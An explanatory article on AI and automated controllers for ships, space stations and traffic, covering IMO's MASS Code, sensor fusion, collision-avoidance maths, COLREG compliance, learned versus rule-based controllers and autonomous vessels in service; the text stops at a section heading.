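# AI controllers for ships, space stations and their traffic: safety, human oversight and assurance

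## What AI controllers do on ships, in traffic centres and on space stations

An AI controller is software that chooses and carries out control actions for a vehicle, a station or a stream of traffic. These controllers steer some cargo ships, help shore centres keep order in crowded waters, dock spacecraft, guide small robots inside a space station and move satellites out of the way of debris. People supervise them from a ship's bridge, a room ashore or mission control. Although they are called AI, much of the software is conventional automation that engineers wrote line by line and that contains no machine learning.

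### The control loop

Steering involves a repeated cycle of sensing the surroundings, interpreting the readings, deciding what to do and acting, then sensing again to find out what the action achieved. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote these four steps into the MASS Code, its new and so far non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. (MASS stands for maritime autonomous surface ship, one that can operate independently of human interaction to a varying degree.) The text of the Code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Under this definition, each step counts as a control action on its own. Software can handle one step and leave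 the others to a person, as it has done on ordinary ships for decades. The radar plots the tracks of other vessels, the autopilot holds a heading, and the officer decides what to do.

Suppose a cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots when its radar picks up a second ship 4.4 nautical miles away on the starboard bow. AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, shows that the second ship is heading due west, also at 12 knots. The controller projects both tracks forward and finds that the ships will pass about 260 metres apart in a quarter of an hour, which is far too close. Under COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, a power-driven ship that has another crossing from its starboard side must keep out of the way and should avoid passing ahead. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard would take the cargo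 ship behind the other at a distance of roughly 1.3 nautical miles. The controller orders the turn and the rudder moves. The controller then repeats the process with the next radar sweep, since the other ship may turn too.

A second example is a cargo spacecraft 200 metres behind a space station on the same orbit, closing at ten centimetres a second. A laser rangefinder and cameras measure the distance and direction to reflectors on the station. The flight computer combines these readings with its record of recent thruster firings to estimate the craft's position, speed and orientation relative to the docking port. It compares that estimate with the planned approach and, if the craft is off course, selects thrusters and fires them briefly, then measures again. Neither example needs machine learning.

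### The people who do this work

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch runs the loop, usually for four hours at a time. The officer keeps a lookout by sight, hearing and radar, checks the ship's position, applies COLREG and calls the master when in doubt. The master (captain) is legally responsible for the ship, even while asleep.

In busy waters, a vessel traffic service (VTS) monitors ships from the shore. Its operators see all the traffic in the area on radar and AIS, and they inform, advise or instruct ships by radio. An instruction normally specifies a result, such as waiting outside a channel, and leaves the helm and engine to the ship's crew. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services* reports that some in the industry initially feared a VTS might impinge on the master's responsibility for navigation, and that IMO adopted guidelines in 1985 partly to settle the matter. Software that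 advises VTS operators is subject to the same limit, because the master still has final command of the ship.

Space operations split the work differently. A station's crew watch an arriving vehicle on cameras and range displays, and can order it to hold, back away or abort. Some vehicles stop a few metres short, and an operator captures them with the station's robotic arm. Flight controllers on the ground do most of the remaining work. They plan the engine burns, monitor the vehicle's data, send it commands, and decide at set points whether the approach may continue.

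### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote, such as turning to starboard when the predicted passing distance falls below one nautical mile and the other ship is crossing from starboard. The rules may involve heavy mathematics, even a search through thousands of candidate routes, and still count as fixed, because a person specified every step. A reviewer can read them, trace which condition leads to which command and write a test for each branch. They can still be unsafe, because rules can interact in ways that nobody foresaw and a program has no good response to a situation that its author never imagined.

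In machine learning, engineers supply examples, or a score to maximise, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model (often millions of them) until its outputs match the examples or score well. A camera system that picks out a fishing boat against the waves usually works this way, because it is nearly impossible to write down what a fishing boat looks like from every angle in every light. These models are hard to check because nobody can tell from the numbers what a model will do with a picture unlike the ones in its training set. Testers therefore run it on many cases and generalise from the results. Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks, but only properties that someone has stated precisely, and "there is a boat in this picture" is hard to state precisely.

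A language model is also a machine-learned model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Its attraction is that it accepts orders in ordinary words and can produce a response to situations that no designer listed. It is also the hardest of these controllers to check beforehand, because any sentence is a possible input, a change of wording can change the answer, the same request may produce different replies, and another program has to turn the words into a rudder angle.

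Real systems mix these techniques. For example, a learned camera detector may feed a collision-avoidance routine made entirely of fixed rules. Calling the whole system "AI" obscures which parts introduce uncertainty, so it is more useful to know which steps of the loop use machine learning.

The MASS Code does not make this distinction. It is described in its own text as technology neutral, and its chapter on software applies the same criteria to every program: a defined range of use, testing throughout its life, and transparent, explainable decisions. An autopilot easily meets the last criterion, but the chapter does not specify what would count as an explanation from a neural network with millions of numbers in it. IMO (2026) referred to "AI-enabled" ships when announcing the Code's adoption, and Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*,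 reads the definition of autonomy in an advanced draft as suggesting control by AI. The adopted definition does not require AI. It covers any process or equipment that its makers designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions, which can include a program of fixed rules.

### From degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

Before it wrote the Code, IMO went through its existing treaties to see how they would apply to ships with more automation, and its safety committee finished its share of that review in May 2021. For the purpose it sorted ships into four degrees, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out:

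- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board who operate the ship and stand ready to take control.
- Degree two: remote control from another location, with seafarers on board.
- Degree three: remote control, with no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The list combines whether people are on board with how many decisions are left to software, so the degrees do not form a single scale. Degrees two and three differ only in whether anyone is on board. A remotely controlled ship at degree two may leave fewer decisions to software than a well-equipped ship at degree one. The definition of degree four does not specify whether there is a crew.

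Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reports for the ship insurer West P&I that forms had begun to ask owners for their vessel's degree of autonomy. This caused practical trouble because, read literally, the lowest degree, degree one, fits much of the world's fleet, where automated processes and decision support are now standard equipment. Crossley advises owners of fully crewed ships with no remote control or autonomous navigation to answer "Not applicable". Under the Code's preamble, likewise, better automation alone does not make a ship a MASS; the ship becomes one when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform.

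Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, makes the broader objection for the industry body Shipping Australia. On one and the same ship, software may run one function, a remote operator another, and people on board a third, and the arrangement may change during the voyage with traffic, weather or the quality of the radio link. The Code therefore describes "modes of operation", a working term that, according to IACS (2026), the international association of the societies that survey and classify ships, IMO's safety committee agreed in June 2023. For each function the ship's documents state which agent performs it, which agent supervises, and where each of them is. An agent may be a person or software. An invented coastal freighter with a small crew might have entries like these:

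| Voyage phase | Function | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Software on board | Watch officer on board |
| Open sea | Engine control | Software on board | Remote operator ashore |
| Harbour approach | Collision avoidance | Watch officer on board | Master on board |
| Harbour approach | Engine control | Remote operator ashore | Master on board |

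No single degree of autonomy fits this freighter, but the old labels are still used. The Code's chapter of definitions contains no scale of degrees, yet the shipping news site gCaptain reported that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy".

Friedman points out that the draft defined autonomous functions by the absence of human intervention yet required human oversight, and she doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist under such rules. Separating performance from supervision partly resolves this, since software may determine every change of course while a person only watches. But her doubt still applies to the adopted text, under which crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function. IMO's reason is that operation without any human interaction "has limitations".

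### When fog blinds the cameras

The Code has a set of terms for what happens as conditions worsen, and people often confuse them. Fog makes a good example.

Suppose a ship detects other vessels with cameras and radar. Each system has an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which it works as intended. The cameras' domain might require visibility of at least two nautical miles. The ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*, which describes the capabilities and limits of all its systems together. The envelope might allow the ship to continue on radar alone in poor visibility, but only in open water and at no more than eight knots.

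Fog comes down and puts the cameras outside their design domain. Under the Code, the system should detect this itself. The ship slows to eight knots and carries on with radar. It is now in a *degraded state*, which means that something has departed from normal and the ship is still inside its envelope, but further trouble could push it out.

Then the radar fails as well. The ship can no longer stay within its envelope, so it enters a *fallback state*, which its designers defined beforehand. In open water that could mean stopping and holding position, but a shipping lane should have a different fallback. The Code allows for several fallback states and calls for a risk assessment of each. The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters one. If it cannot reach any fallback state, contingency plans apply. The Code uses the term "unsafe state" for a ship that is outside its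 envelope and not in a fallback state.

The ship's response to fog depends on how its designers defined the envelope. IMO lists visibility among the limits that an envelope may contain. If this ship's envelope had required two miles of visibility for the ship as a whole, the same fog would have put it directly into a fallback state, regardless of its radar. Small wooden and plastic boats return weak radar echoes, so the claim that radar alone is enough at eight knots needs evidence. The Code's terms are also not fully consistent. One clause on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps running at reduced performance, which would be a degraded state elsewhere in the Code.

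The first step, detecting that the cameras cannot see, may be the hardest. It is easy in thick fog, but in thin fog a learned detector still receives a picture, finds no boats in it, and gives the same output as it would for an empty sea.

### Why a spacecraft cannot simply stop

In most fallback states, a ship slows down or stops. In open water, this gives a person time to work out what has gone wrong. But a large loaded ship at full speed may travel a couple of kilometres or more before it stops, and once stopped it drifts with wind and current, which in a narrow channel can be worse than carrying on.

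Nothing comparable is possible in orbit. A station in low orbit and a craft approaching it both travel at about 7.7 kilometres a second, even with their engines off. The craft can match the station's velocity, but it will start to drift relative to the station again unless it is directly ahead or behind on the same orbit.

If the cargo craft 200 metres behind the station starts from rest relative to it, pushes itself forward at ten centimetres a second and then loses all its thrusters, it closes in by some 40 metres over about ten minutes. But the push also puts it on a slightly higher and slower orbit, so it rises and begins to fall back. After one full orbit, about 92 minutes, it is some 1.7 kilometres behind its starting position relative to the station. (The distance is three times the added speed multiplied by the orbital period.) Doing nothing is therefore safe from 200 metres, but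 from 30 metres the same push would carry the craft into the station before it could fall back.

Mission planners therefore have to decide on the safe response before the approach begins. For each point on the path, they calculate where the craft would coast if its engines failed there. For the last stretch, where coasting would end in a collision, they prepare a retreat manoeuvre and keep enough working thrusters in reserve to fly it.

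## How a ship's system detects other vessels and chooses a manoeuvre

A ship's controller can avoid only the vessels that its sensors detect. Most large ships already carry radar, AIS and a satellite positioning receiver. Makers of autonomous navigation systems add cameras and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software that finds vessels in camera images is nearly always machine-learned, while radar tracking and AIS decoding usually use fixed rules. The software that decides where to steer may be machine-learned or use fixed rules.

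### What each sensor contributes

Radar sends out radio pulses, and the timing and direction of the echoes give the range and bearing of whatever reflected them. It works in the dark and needs no cooperation from the other vessel. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the types that ships carry. S-band radar, which uses the longer wavelength, works well in bad weather at long range, but it separates objects only if they are at least 1 to 2.3 degrees apart in bearing. At four nautical miles, one degree is about 130 metres, so two boats side by side can merge into a single echo. X-band radar resolves smaller objects, but rain and snow weaken it more. Both also pick up echoes from waves, which can hide a small plastic boat.

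The positions that ships report over AIS are accurate to about ten metres, and weather hardly affects them. But AIS only relays what the other ship's equipment transmits. Crews can switch it off, the data can be false, and many small craft don't have to carry it.

Cameras show a vessel's type and which way it is pointing, but they work less well in glare, darkness, rain and fog. Liu and colleagues give the usual formula for the brightness of a point in a foggy picture, g = f·t + A(1 − t), where f is the point's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. The second term is the same for a boat and the water next to it, so fog reduces the contrast between them to t times its clear-air value. If a tenth of the light gets through, a difference of 50 brightness levels falls to five. Thermal cameras work at night, but heavy rain and warm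 backgrounds interfere with them.

Satellite positioning gives only the ship's own position, which the controller needs to follow a chart and interpret AIS reports. AIS gives the latitude and longitude of other ships, and the controller subtracts its own position to calculate how far away they are. Radar measures that distance directly. An error in the ship's own position therefore shifts every AIS target by the same amount and in the same direction but leaves the radar echoes unchanged, so comparing the two can reveal the error.

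### Merging the readings into tracks

Sensor fusion turns these separate readings into one list of vessels, each with an estimated position and velocity. The software first converts all readings to the same time and coordinates. It then groups readings that appear to come from the same vessel, updates that vessel's track, starts new tracks for readings that match no existing track, and drops tracks that have had no recent readings.

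The update step usually relies on a Kalman filter, a standard mathematical method from around 1960 that involves no machine learning. The filter predicts the vessel's current position, compares it with the new reading and picks a point between them, closer to the one with the smaller assumed error. It weights each source by the inverse of its squared error, so if radar has a typical error of 100 metres and AIS has one of ten metres, AIS counts for 99% of the result. This works well as long as AIS is correct. If the other ship's transmitter is off by 300 metres, the fused position is off by 297, even though the radar position was roughly right.

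Designers limit this damage with a gate, a rule that excludes any reading too far from the prediction. A large AIS error then doesn't change the existing track but creates a second, false vessel, and the crew or the system has to work out which vessel is real. An error that is small or grows slowly can still pass through the gate.

The ship's system can also check the filter's error estimates against new readings. If the readings keep landing further from the filter's predictions than the estimates allow, the estimates are too low. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to calculate a trust factor of 1/(1 + D), where D is the gap between the filter's estimated error and the error implied by its recent misses. The paper's controller for small uncrewed boats keeps a wider margin around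 a vessel when D is large.

### Jammed and false positions

Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and normally raises an alarm. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, and is more dangerous because the receiver shows a wrong position without raising an alarm.

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, reported that the maritime data firm Windward considered spoofing the likely cause. The tracking firm Pole Star Global agreed, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. There was certainly interference in the area. gCaptain reported that the naval liaison office UK Maritime Trade Operations had several matching reports the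 day before of disruption that lasted for hours. The ship's own AIS track jumped about, and once put the vessel some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025).

Spoofing is a plausible but so far unproven cause of the grounding. These attributions come from companies that analyse vessel data, not from an accident investigator, and Inside GNSS notes that the operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed them. The jumps show that the position in the ship's AIS broadcasts was wrong, but not what the officers had on their chart display in the last minutes or whether they were checking it against the radar.

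Software can easily detect a false position that jumps 80 kilometres, because no ship moves that fast. A drift of a metre or two a second is harder to detect because it looks like the effect of a current. To catch it, the controller needs evidence that doesn't come from satellites, such as the radar range to a charted headland, the depth under the keel, or a shared offset between AIS targets and their radar echoes. The danger also varies over time, and in October 2025 MSCIO's *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT 17 OCT 23 OCT*, which covers the waters around the Red Sea and the Gulf, warned masters not to trust a recent fall in the number of reports.

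### How many vessels a camera system misses

Lloyd's Register, a British classification society, tested a system by the company Orca AI that finds vessels in camera images. According to MarineLink's *AI at Sea*, the test covered an 828-nautical-mile voyage in the Mediterranean. Across 739 targets, the system had 94% precision, 98.6% recall and no outages.

Recall is the share of real vessels that the system detected, and precision is the share of its detections that were real vessels. MarineLink doesn't specify whether the 739 were real vessels or detections, but either way the system missed about ten vessels and raised about 45 false alarms. It missed about one vessel every 80 miles, or one every seven hours at 12 knots.

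This result is hard to judge because the article doesn't give the positions of the missed boats or the distances at which the system detected the others. Missing a boat dead ahead is much more dangerous than missing one two miles off the beam, and a boat found only at 200 metres may still count as found. The targets included small craft and craft with weak radar echoes, but the article has no separate figure for them. Ten misses on one voyage are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the misses were independent, the true miss rate could be between roughly 0.7% and 2.5%.

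Radar will detect some of the vessels that the cameras miss. If it missed 5% of vessels, independently of the cameras, the two together would miss only seven in 10,000. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a low boat among steep waves is hard to detect with either.

### Time and distance at the closest approach

Once the controller has tracks, it calculates how close each vessel will come. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship (the one doing the calculating) and v its velocity relative to own ship. If neither ship changes course or speed, then

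TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

The product r·v is negative while the ships are approaching each other, so the TCPA is positive. A negative TCPA means the closest approach has passed.

For example, own ship might be heading north at 12 knots while another ship, four nautical miles east and four north of it, heads west at the same speed. In (east, north) coordinates, r is (4, 4). Subtracting own ship's velocity, (0, 12), from the other ship's, (−12, 0), gives a v of (−12, −12). Then r·v is −96 and |v|² is 288, so the TCPA is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. In that time the relative position changes by (−4, −4), so the CPA is zero and the ships will collide.

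The controller can repeat the calculation for other courses and speeds. The table assumes that own ship changes course or speed instantly, which no real ship can do.

| Own ship's action | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | How the ships pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 20 | Collision |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.5 | 16 | Own ship goes behind the other |
| Turn 60° to starboard | 2.8 | 13 | Own ship goes behind the other |
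| Slow to 6 knots | 1.8 | 24 | Own ship goes behind the other |
| Turn 60° to port | 2.8 | 47 | Own ship crosses ahead of the other |

The two 60-degree turns give the same CPA, so CPA alone gives no reason to choose one over the other, although the turn to port keeps the ships near each other for more than half an hour longer and takes own ship across the other's bow. The preference for starboard has to come from COLREG.

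Small errors in the tracks also affect the result. If the other ship's real course differs from the estimate by five degrees, the predicted closest point of approach (CPA) is wrong by a quarter of a nautical mile, or about 460 metres.

### What COLREG requires, and what it leaves open

Eight of the rules do most of the work here:

- Rule 2: obeying the rules excuses nobody from neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or special circumstances require. A ship may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.
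- Rule 5: every ship keeps a proper look-out at all times, by sight and hearing and by any other suitable means it has.
- Rule 8: a ship that acts to avoid a collision does so in ample time, and with a change large enough for the other ship to notice.
- Rule 13: an overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship that it is overtaking.
- Rule 14: two power-driven ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard.
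- Rule 15: when two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way.
- Rule 16: the give-way ship takes early and substantial action.
- Rule 17: the other ship, the stand-on ship, keeps its course and speed. It may act once the give-way ship is clearly failing to, and must act when the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision.

Rules 13 to 15 of COLREG translate fairly easily into angles, although COLREG gives no angle for a head-on encounter. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm*, call an encounter head-on if the other ship is within 15 degrees of the bow, overtaking if it is more than 112.5 degrees from the bow on either side, and crossing in between. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding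 Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, note that some studies use 15 degrees for the head-on limit and others five, and choose five. If an oncoming ship is ten degrees off the port bow, a system with the 15-degree limit turns its ship to starboard, while one with the five-degree limit holds course. Rule 14 partly resolves this because it requires a ship in doubt to treat the encounter as head-on, but a programmer still has to decide what counts as doubt.

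"Ample time" is harder to define. In the worked encounter, the 60-degree turn gives a CPA of 2.8 miles if the ship makes it at once, 1.4 miles if it waits ten minutes and 0.7 miles if it waits fifteen. The rules don't specify when the time stops being ample. That depends on how fast the ship turns, how much room it has, and whether the other ship's crew are becoming anxious. A tanker may need to act three miles earlier than a ferry. The software needs a threshold, so programmers choose one and the ship follows it.

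In Rule 2, "the ordinary practice of seamen" refers to what competent officers would have done, not to a specific manoeuvre. A court decides what that was afterwards, with the help of expert assessors. An officer may slow down well before reaching a fleet of fishing boats, having learned that small boats turn without warning. To code this, a programmer would have to list such habits and the conditions for each, but Rule 2 is meant to cover situations that such a list would miss.

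*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes using fuzzy logic to replace a sharp threshold with degrees. The system uses distance, speed and manoeuvrability to produce a graded result such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". Its response therefore doesn't jump at a boundary, but an engineer still chooses where each grade begins.

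### Choosing a manoeuvre by prediction

Model predictive control is the main method for choosing manoeuvres without machine learning. It works much like the table above, except that it tries many more options and uses a realistic model of how the ship moves. In each cycle, the controller

1. takes the latest tracks and predicts where the other vessels will go, usually in a straight line;
2. simulates own ship over the next several minutes for each candidate plan of turns and speed changes, including the delay before a heavy hull responds;
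3. discards plans that run aground or come too close to another vessel;
4. scores the rest, with penalties for small passing distances, lost time, sharp turns and breaches of COLREG such as crossing ahead;
5. carries out the first few seconds of the best plan, and then starts again with new sensor readings.

The method works because it starts again each time, correcting for a wrong prediction as soon as the other ship does something else. The engineers express their preferences as numerical limits and penalties, which a reviewer can read and dispute. In the worked encounter, the 30-degree turn is enough if they require one mile of clearance, but the ship turns 60 degrees if they require two.

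One weak point is computing time, which Patil and colleagues note can rise considerably with heavier traffic and longer predictions. The other is the assumption that other ships will travel in a straight line, which is wrong when a ship turns to comply with COLREG.

Patil's group, which includes staff of the classification society ABS, avoids the long search by considering only the ship's next velocity. For each other vessel, the method calculates the velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships then held their course and speed. It enlarges that set to allow for sensor error, treats shallow water as another obstacle, and uses COLREG to decide which side to pass on. It then picks the permitted velocity closest to the ship's intended velocity. In simulation, the calculation took under six milliseconds, and the controller repeated it ten times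 a second.

The group reports closest passes of 552 and 597 metres (about 0.3 nautical miles) in two simulated encounters, one head-on and one with a second ship crossing from starboard. All ships were travelling at about 19 knots, so the head-on pair closed at nearly 39 knots. Many officers would want more distance at that speed in open water. When no safe velocity exists, the method orders a stop, but large ships cannot stop quickly.

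### Choosing a manoeuvre by training

With reinforcement learning, the search for good manoeuvres takes place in simulation before the voyage. A program steers a simulated ship through a huge number of encounters, gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. At sea, a neural network takes in the situation and immediately outputs a command, without comparing plans.

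The designers have to define a state, an action and a reward. The *state* is the information the network receives. Zhao and colleagues list the ship's own position, speeds, rate of turn and heading, and elsewhere in their paper mention the relative positions and velocities of other vessels. The *action* is what the network controls, in their case a rudder angle of up to 35 degrees to either side. The *reward* is a points system, which in their case gives 1,000 points for arriving within a tenth of a mile of the destination, 500 for satisfying COLREG, smaller amounts for staying near the route, and a heavy penalty for a collision.

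Both Zhao's and Zhang's groups train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses two networks. The actor assigns a probability to each possible action, and the critic predicts how many points will follow from the current state. After a batch of simulated sailing, the algorithm compares the points that each action led to with the critic's prediction. Actions that did better than predicted become more likely, and the others become less likely. PPO limits how much a single update can change the policy (the trained rule that turns states into actions), because one lucky batch could otherwise ruin a policy that was working. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 15% and trained for five million steps of a tenth of a second each, or almost six days of simulated sailing.

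They also discount future points by 1% per step, so a collision ten seconds ahead counts for 37% of its full penalty, and one 30 seconds ahead for about 5%. This may suit their two-metre boats, which turn quickly. On a tanker, the same setting would produce a controller that gives almost no weight to anything more than a minute away.

The points system used by Zhang and colleagues deducts 300 points for a collision and awards 30 for every metre of progress towards the goal, so a collision cancels out ten metres of progress on a course of about 30 metres. Arriving safely is still the best outcome, because a boat that collides also loses all the points it could have earned afterwards. The reward contains no term for COLREG. A separate safety layer, made of fixed mathematics, handles those rules after the network has produced a command. It adjusts the command to starboard in head-on and give-way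 encounters, then finds the nearest command that keeps the boat clear of the others. In dense traffic, where no command may satisfy every limit, the layer can relax the limits at a penalty.

### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues refer to extensive simulations but show only three, all in calm water. One has two fixed obstacles, one has a crossing ship and one has an oncoming ship. They left out a comparison with ordinary PPO, saying it would be misleading. More seriously, they count the controller's early turn to starboard in the crossing test as giving way correctly under Rule 15, although on the plotted coordinates own ship should have stood on. Own ship starts at (1000, 1000) and heads for the upper right of the plot, while the other ship starts at (1000, 4000) and heads for the lower right, so it approaches from own ship's port side.

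Zhang and colleagues ran far more tests, also only in simulation. Their boats crossed a 32-metre square among three to ten others, which moved in straight lines and never reacted. In one experiment with three to six other boats, the researchers made the tracking data much noisier and two seconds old for three seconds of each run, and the filter received no signal of the change. Over 4,000 runs with five separately trained networks, the learned policy reached its goal in 91.4% and collided in 8.5%. A predictive controller run for comparison collided in 61.25% of 800 runs. It also needed 298 milliseconds per decision, in a system that makes one every 100 milliseconds. These results are weak evidence about predictive control on ships, because ships have minutes to decide and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

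Across 1,600 scenarios with three to ten other boats, a boat steered by the learned policy alone failed to reach its destination in 262. Adding an existing safety layer reduced this to 192, and using the new one instead reduced it to 102. With ten other boats, more than the policy was trained with, the boat still failed to arrive in 36 of 200 scenarios under the new layer.

The results for COLREG compliance were much worse. Zhang and colleagues counted an encounter as compliant if the manoeuvre was timely and substantial, kept a safe distance, resolved the encounter and passed on a valid side. Without the safety layer, 49.0% of head-on and give-way encounters met this standard, and with it, 52.3% did. The boats nearly always avoided collisions but broke the rules in about half of these encounters, which collision figures alone would not show.

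*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a benchmark built on a data-driven simulator, similarly showed that ships can reach their goals more often without becoming much safer. Two methods for improving a policy that imitates recorded behaviour raised the share of ships that reached their goal by between 1.7 and 8.1 percentage points across four regions, but collision rates changed by no more than 1.4 points. In one region, the method with the highest share of ships reaching their goal (96.7%) still had a collision rate of 20.5%. Only the addition of a component called PAR greatly reduced collision rates, to between 1.1% and 3.4%.

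A good result from one trained network also doesn't guarantee that another network trained the same way will do well. In *JaxNaviSim*, PPO succeeded 33.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers. Some runs evidently learned the task, while others learned almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw a spread of more than 11 points for two of their comparison methods.

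Scenarios drawn at random may also be too easy. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) used learned opponents to steer other ships into positions that were difficult for the ship under test, which collided in 54 to 68 of 100 runs. All of these experiments, including Patil's, took place only in simulation. *Sim2Sea* (2026) addresses the step from simulator to water.

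### Can software comply with COLREG?

When two ships meet in open water and good visibility, there is little reason to doubt that a fixed-rule program can follow the collision-avoidance rules. Each ship's duties follow from bearings and speeds, and the program can apply them more consistently than a tired officer. Whether programs can do this in other situations is disputed.

Verma, Varghese and colleagues argue in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* that COLREG was written for pairs of ships and does not rank its rules. A deep-draught tanker in a narrow channel may be the stand-on ship under the rule for channels, the give-way ship under the crossing rule, and an overtaking ship at the same time. They add that most existing products and prototypes encode only Rule 8 and Rules 13 to 17, because those rules can be reduced to geometry.

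Their solution is a nine-tier ranking derived from the wording of the rules and from court judgments. Immediate danger comes first, followed by the status of the vessels (a ship not under command outranks an ordinary one), visibility, location and the type of encounter. The program is written in symbolic logic and prints the chain of rules behind every manoeuvre, which a neural network can't do. The team demonstrates the program on three scenarios. Their ranking answers the objection that no ranking is possible, but COLREG doesn't contain one, and a court could disagree with theirs.

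In 2015 the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali through a narrow channel when it collided with the tanker Alexandra I, which was waiting outside for a pilot. The tanker had Ever Smart on its starboard side, so the crossing rule would have required it to give way. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020), the first judge found that the rule did not apply because the tanker's course was not "sufficiently defined". The tanker had been moving at one or two knots on a course that wandered between 081 and 127 degrees. The Court of Appeal agreed. The firm asked how a programmer should interpret the ruling, and whether three knots, or a course that varied by only 20 degrees, would have been enough for the rule to apply.

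In 2021 the UK Supreme Court overturned the ruling and held that the crossing rule can apply even when a ship is not on a steady course. According to Verma and colleagues' summary of the judgment, the rule also applies until the incoming ship is on its final approach to the channel. A controller carefully programmed in 2020 to follow English case law would therefore have been wrong a year later. Its programmers could find the relevant line and change it, but with a trained network they would have to alter the reward or the examples, retrain the network and test everything again.

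Rules 11 to 18 apply to ships in sight of one another. Rule 19, which has no stand-on ship, applies to ships that are not in sight of one another in or near restricted visibility. Norton Rose Fulbright argues that "in sight" refers to human eyes. On that reading, an autonomous ship whose thermal camera showed another ship clearly through fog would still have to follow Rule 19, because the people on the other bridge would be following it. The software therefore has to estimate what a person could see. This is feasible with a visibility sensor in uniform fog, but much less so in patchy fog.

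Rule 2 allows for situations in which a ship should break the other rules. Norton Rose Fulbright contends that designers can't identify all of these in advance, and that machine learning will therefore be necessary. But a learning system needs examples of such situations, and collisions and near misses are rare in the records. Simulators can generate any number of examples, though only of the kinds someone thought to simulate. Norton Rose Fulbright is right about the limits of fixed rules, but a trained network doesn't necessarily do better. The 52% in Zhang's experiment doesn't suggest that it would, although a reward that included COLREG might raise that figure.

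Defenders of automation reply that people are a poor standard. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of COLREG were the largest contributing factor, and Verma and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of major collisions involved at least one breach. Both figures cover only collisions, so they don't measure how often crews break the rules without an accident and can't be compared with a simulated compliance rate. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the MAXCMAS project of Rolls-Royce and Lloyd's Register went further, claiming that its system was "indistinguishable from good seafarer behaviour", even when the other ship failed to give way. The firm treats this as the developers' claim and points out that a test couldn't confirm it, because good behaviour isn't a fixed standard.

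A ship may often be able to stay safe without settling which vessel must legally give way. On the night Ever Smart collided with the tanker Alexandra I, the tanker had its AIS off. Ever Smart was doing 11.8 knots on the wrong side of the channel, and its master saw the tanker only when the tanker switched on its deck lights, three seconds before the collision. Norton Rose Fulbright thinks that a thermal camera might have detected the tanker much earlier, and that software could have kept Ever Smart to the starboard side at a safe speed. The two ships might then have passed well clear of each other, whichever had to give way.

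## Autonomous ships in service and in trials

By mid-2026, a handful of merchant ships were navigating themselves on commercial routes with crews still aboard. Small survey vessels were working at sea for weeks with nobody on board, operated by people on shore. The plan to let a large ship cross open ocean with nobody on the bridge was still a design study.

| Vessel | Waters | Who or what controls it | People aboard | Latest known status |
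|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland, 80 m container ship | Norwegian coast | Software, under a bridge crew | Bridge crew | In service; shore supervision on trial, February 2026 |
| Marit and Therese, electric cargo ferries | Oslofjord | Software, under a bridge crew | Two on Marit | Marit awaiting final approval, July 2026 |
| Reach Remote 1, 24 m survey vessel | North Sea | Operators ashore | None | Full Norwegian certificate, February 2026 |
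| Olympia Dream Seto, passenger and car ferry | Seto Inland Sea, Japan | Software, under a crew | Crew and passengers | Government certificate, December 2025 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, 173 m truck carrier | Japan's Pacific coast | Software, under a crew | Crew | Passed government inspection, February 2026 |
| Polaris ore carrier, 325,000 tonnes | Open ocean | Software, while the bridge is empty (planned) | Crew, away from the bridge | Study launched June 2026 |

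### Yara Birkeland and the Oslofjord ferries

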